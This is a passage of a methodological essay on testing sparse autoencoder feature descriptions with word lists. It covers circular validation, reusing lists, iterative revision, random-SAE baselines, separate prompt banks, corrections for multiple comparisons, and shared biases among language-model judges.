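- The tester uses a list to select a feature, then uses it again to validate the feature.
- The tester, or a program, revises the description until the feature passes.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

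Even if a language model writes both the description and the word list, the tester still measures whether the feature fires by running the words through the model under study, so a description can fail on words chosen to fit it. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs. When He and colleagues tested texts written from that description, the feature did not fire. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

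A pass is weaker evidence, because an inaccurate description may pass too. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that researchers read the strongest examples of 200 random features in Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in 155 of them. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45. So if a feature has a clear pattern, its description has roughly a 50% chance of being accurate before any test.

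Suppose that an accurate description passes 95% of the time. Suppose also that an inaccurate one passes 20% of the time with an independent list, but 70% of the time with a list that has the same gaps as the description. Starting from even odds, the chance that the description is accurate would be:

| Source of the list | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the description | 83% | 6% |
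| Shared with the description | 58% | 14% |

When the words and the description share a source, a pass barely changes the odds that the description is accurate, but a failure still lowers them to one in seven. This assumes that the listed words fit the description. If the language model lists words that don't, accurate descriptions will fail too.

### Words from the examples behind the description

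*Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for SAE features, points out that researchers label a feature from its top-activating examples and then cite the same examples as confirmation, which is circular. A word list can avoid this only if it contains words that were not in the examples.

Let h be the share of all listed words on which the feature fires, and c the share that came from its examples. If the feature fires on every word from the examples, its sensitivity on the new words is

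s = (h − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a feature fires on 14 of 20 names of fruit, including all 12 that came from its examples. It fires on only 2 of the 8 new names, so its sensitivity is 25% rather than 70%.

The word list can overlap with the examples even if no words were copied from them. A language model asked for 20 fruits will probably begin with "apple" and "banana", which are also the fruits most likely to occur in the examples. The tester can search the examples for each listed word and its other forms, and report results separately for the words that don't appear there.

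Words repeated from the original passage are still useful when the feature doesn't fire on them. If the feature fired on "stop" in the original passage but not in a new sentence, the word alone isn't enough to activate it, and the description has left out part of the context.

*Case Study* recommends a stricter check, in which a separate method, such as analysing the model's weights, predicts the concept before anyone looks at the activations. Agreement between the prediction and the activations would be good evidence, but disagreement would be harder to interpret because the words that a feature promotes in the output often differ from the words that make it fire.

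### One model as writer and judge

Kim and colleagues call the usual process "self-referential" because language models both write and evaluate the descriptions. In *SAEBench* (2025), for example, one language model describes each feature and another takes a detection test. The correct answers come from the feature's real activations, so a mistake that both models make doesn't raise the score unless the activations happen to match it. Clues in how the test items are built can still raise the score.

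Two similar models may interpret a loose phrase such as "technical terms" in the same way when a person would not. A high score would then show only that the description works for models of that kind. This risk is greater when the judge rates how well a passage fits a description, as in the rubric of Templeton and colleagues, because the tester knows that the feature fired but has only the judge's opinion on whether the passage fits.

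Kim and colleagues compared rules based on automated scores with the judgments of three experts on 233 features. For some of these features, the activating examples had no coherent pattern. The rules identified 10% of these features and labeled 58% as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. The rules did better at recognizing good descriptions, finding 84% of them compared with 55% to 75% for the experts. The correct answers weren't fully independent of language models, because one of the researchers decided them after consulting the reasons Claude Opus 4.8 gave for its own labels.

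Automated scores can also be too low. Of eight features that Tian and colleagues examined with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but interpretability scores of 0.6 or less, most seemed interpretable. When a model scores its own descriptions, it may therefore give a low score to a good description because it judged it poorly.

### Selecting and validating with the same list

Suppose a tester wants a feature for weather. They run 20 weather words through an SAE with 16,384 features and keep every feature that fires on at least 8. Suppose also that none of the features has anything to do with weather, and that each fires on any word with probability 0.1, independently. The expected number of features that the tester keeps is

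16,384 · Σ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 7, summing from k = 8 to 20

Each of the seven appears to have a sensitivity of at least 40%, although its true rate is 10%. Running the same list again would give the same result, because the same words produce the same activations. On 20 new words, each feature would fire on about two, and the chance that any of the seven would fire on eight or more again is about 0.3%.

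A firing rate of 0.1 is high for single words, because SAE features fire rarely. It is more realistic if the tester uses sentences and records each feature's highest activation in each one. A feature that fires at random on 0.5% of tokens would fire at least once in about 10% of 20-token sentences. Rates also vary between features, and a feature that fires on 30% of words would fire on at least 8 of 20 words about 23% of the time. Most features that pass by chance will therefore be ones that fire often, and the tester can identify them by checking how often each feature fires on control words.

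Features can also pass because the listed words have something else in common. In an experiment posted on a forum, a researcher chose ten abstract terms, such as "censorship" and "privacy", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "atmosphere", put them into five kinds of prompt, and ran the prompts through a small Gemma 3 model with an SAE of about 16,000 features. A feature counted as robust if its average activation was at least twice as high for one group as for the other in at least four of the five kinds of prompt. The researcher found 18 robust features for abstract terms and 57 for concrete ones.

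According to Neuronpedia, one of the 57 features responds to the letter m, which occurs in several of the concrete words. The researcher judged that about 30% of the features were coincidences of this sort. The rest had more plausible descriptions, such as blood, astronomy and mineralogy.

All 75 robust features also fired in a set of about 280 Wikipedia sentences, but this doesn't validate them. The sentences contained the same 20 terms, so a feature for the letter m would fire there too. New prompts and sentences with the same terms can show whether a feature depends on the surrounding text, but testing whether it responds to concreteness requires new terms.

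### Revising the description until it passes

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a program that writes 24 test cases for a feature, including positive, negative and deliberately difficult ones. The program revises and retests the feature's description until it predicts the feature's response in at least 80% of cases or the program runs out of attempts.

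Repeated attempts make a pass more likely. A description that is right on 70% of suitable cases has an 11% chance of getting at least 20 out of 24 right. If the program wrote new cases for each of five attempts and the revisions did not improve the description, it would have a 44% chance of passing at least once. If the program reused the same cases, it could revise the description to fit only those cases.

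Revising a description can correct mistakes. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GPT-5 to propose several descriptions of a feature, write test texts, analyse the feature's response, and accept, reject or revise each description. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not fire on "won't" or "don't", so GPT-5 narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". For a feature described as responding to locks in computer code, GPT-5 tested a sentence about a lock on a door. The feature did not fire, which supported the description.

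Han and colleagues compared their final descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten features per layer, in four layers of each of three models. On newly written texts, average generative accuracy was 0.59 for their descriptions and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. For predicting activations on held-out data, the averages were 0.71 and 0.64. Generative accuracy improved more, but it is the measure that most resembles the tests used during revision, and the gain may partly reflect narrower descriptions. The gain on held-out data is better evidence of improvement because that data played no part in the revisions.

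Passing after several revisions shows that the description fits the cases used to revise it. To learn more, the tester should set aside another list and use it only once, after the last revision.

### What partly random features can score

Even if a feature passes a fair test, that doesn't show that training the SAE produced it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three versions of an SAE in which part of the network stayed random or close to it during training. In the first, each feature's direction was random and fixed. In the second, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder weights, which largely determine what text activates each feature, were random and fixed.

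| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the model's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third measure most resembles a word-list test. The tester selects the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then checks how well those features predict whether a text contains the concept. The researchers conclude that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

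This is a different kind of chance from the weather example. A random direction may happen to point partly towards a concept that the model represents, and it will then also respond to new words for that concept. It would therefore pass a test with a second list, which would be evidence that the feature responds to the words, but not that the SAE has found a distinct part of the model's workings.

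The partly random SAEs still learned a lot, and even their restricted directions could turn strongly towards a concept. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned in training. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions at each layer, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The version with a random encoder is the best comparison for word lists, because the lists test what makes a feature fire. At one sparsity setting, its best single feature detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. About 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, and some of these would probably pass a word-list test. Before crediting a pass to the SAE's training, a tester should therefore run the same list, with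 the same selection, through an SAE with a random encoder.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar comparison with a randomised version of the whole language model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Similarly, an analysis of a BERT model with random weights found activity that correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

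A correction for multiple comparisons would remove that result, but it would not remove effects that are clearly above chance yet no larger than in a random network. Word lists can produce such effects because even a random network converts each token into its own fixed set of numbers, so a feature could fire consistently on "coffee" in a model that has learned nothing about coffee.

### Separate word banks

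The most direct way to avoid reusing a list is to write two. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) do this for face recognition in *SCOUT*. They look for features that respond to attributes such as a beard or a baseball hat, using a model that scores photographs against written prompts. They use one bank of prompts to find and check the features, and another to measure whether amplifying a feature adds the attribute to a reconstructed face. A feature therefore can't succeed just because it suits the wording of particular prompts.

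The same scoring model is used with both prompt banks, however, so if it misclassifies headscarves as hats with one, it will probably do so with the other. The researchers also reuse the discovery prompts to check whether the faces that most strongly activate a feature have the attribute, so that check isn't independent of the selection.

How the tester divides a word list affects whether the two banks are independent. If "freeze" is in one bank and "freezing" in the other, the second bank partly repeats the first. Splitting one author's list at random also leaves any accidental pattern in both halves. If the forum researcher's concrete terms had been split this way, the letter m would probably have been common in both halves.

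### Lists fixed in advance and written blind

For *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers registered their measures and main comparisons before running the experiments. They chose a training setting using pilot runs separate from the 13 test runs, and labeled any comparison designed after seeing results as exploratory. A tester can similarly publish the words, the threshold and the pass mark before running a list. This prevents the tester from dropping awkward words later, but it doesn't improve a badly chosen list.

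It also helps if the person who writes the list hasn't seen the feature's examples. Reading order mattered in the study by Kim and colleagues. One of the three experts read the machine-written descriptions before the examples, and later changed three judgments. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information received. They didn't see it in the two experts who read the examples first.

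A person who knows only the description can still choose words too narrowly, as research on seed words has shown. Human interpretations can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head, a model component that draws information from earlier tokens. Earlier researchers had said that this head attends to the previous token, but in 150 new examples that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

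### Shuffled descriptions and corrections for search

The word-list equivalent of Chen's shuffled descriptions is to run each feature on lists written for other features. This exposes features that fire on almost anything. But it can't detect copied words, because a feature will fire more on a list copied from its own examples than on other lists, even if its description is useless.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) changes the feature instead of the list. The researchers assigned each feature a concept, the next token most over-represented when the feature fired, and then ablated the feature on separate text. Ablation specifically harmed predictions of that token for 45% of the strongest candidates, but for only 0.5% of control features with similar activity and the same assigned concepts. The associations were far more reliable than chance, but more than half of the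 candidates showed no specific effect.

A tester who searches a whole dictionary can also require a higher score. In the weather example, requiring 11 hits instead of 8 reduces the expected number of features that pass by chance from 7 to about 0.01. But a feature that fires on half of all weather words would then be more likely to fail than to pass.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a less strict correction, which limits the share of false finds instead of trying to exclude them all. The task was to find features related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Each feature got a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no link of its own to sentiment. A classifier then received both, and the feature's score was

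W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a feature unrelated to sentiment, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so we can estimate how many strongly positive scores are due to chance from the number of strongly negative ones. Enkhbayar set a target of at most 10% false finds and selected 129 of 512 features, so about 13 of them could be false.

The guarantee depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, but most SAE features are zero most of the time. The method also needs more sentences than features, so the study covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. This left out the rare features that researchers often want to find. No correction of this kind would remove the feature for the letter m, because its link to the listed words is real.

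Even with separate data and corrections, a test does not show that the model uses a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used both. In one of its examples, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

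### Selectivity tests with neutrinos

A selectivity test checks whether a feature tracks the intended concept or something that usually accompanies it. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a model that works out the direction of neutrinos, particles that produce faint light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the model. They found candidate features on one set of events, tested them on another and ran interventions on a third, with all thresholds fixed in advance.

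The AUROC for each candidate measured how well the candidate separated events with the concept from events without it. A second comparison used only events that were similar in five other respects: the number of light pulses, the total charge, the number of reliable pulses and two angles of the neutrino's path.

| Events on which the feature fires | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|
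| Bright, with few noise-prone pulses | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Few noise-prone pulses | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Mostly noise-prone pulses | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Many candidates failed. One feature's average activation rose steadily with brightness, but the feature couldn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones. Several others seemed to track the neutrino's direction, but none passed.

The tests also improved the description of the first feature in the table. Events with few noise-prone pulses, which the researchers call clean, tend to be brighter, so the feature might have responded to either property. Among clean events alone, it still separated bright from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82, so the researchers described it as a feature for bright, clean events rather than for clean events in general.

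Matching concept words and control words on several properties at once is hard with 20 words, whereas the neutrino study had about 60,000 events for testing alone. Matching also controls only for properties the tester has thought of, and few people would think to match words on whether they contain the letter m.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained three more SAEs with different random starts. A feature like the first one appeared in all four SAEs and passed every test in three of them. The feature for noise-prone pulses passed only in the original SAE. Retraining shows which features depend on one particular SAE, but every SAE may well combine a concept with the things that usually occur alongside it.

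### Shared habits among language models

Using different language models for the description, the list and the verdict is an easy precaution, but the models may share biases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They collected descriptions from three models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Google, and treated agreement as a sign of reliability, but they also used one of the three as the scorer. Three models that each misread a feature 20% of the time will all be wrong about 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same errors. Agreement among the models can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

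A model may also have memorised the expected answer. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of model components with published ones. They found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. A language model asked to test a well-known feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, may likewise have memorised what researchers have written about it.

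A tester who wants a list made without language models can take the words from a thesaurus or an older psychology experiment. The tester would still have to check that the words fit the description, and the test would cover only the words in that source.
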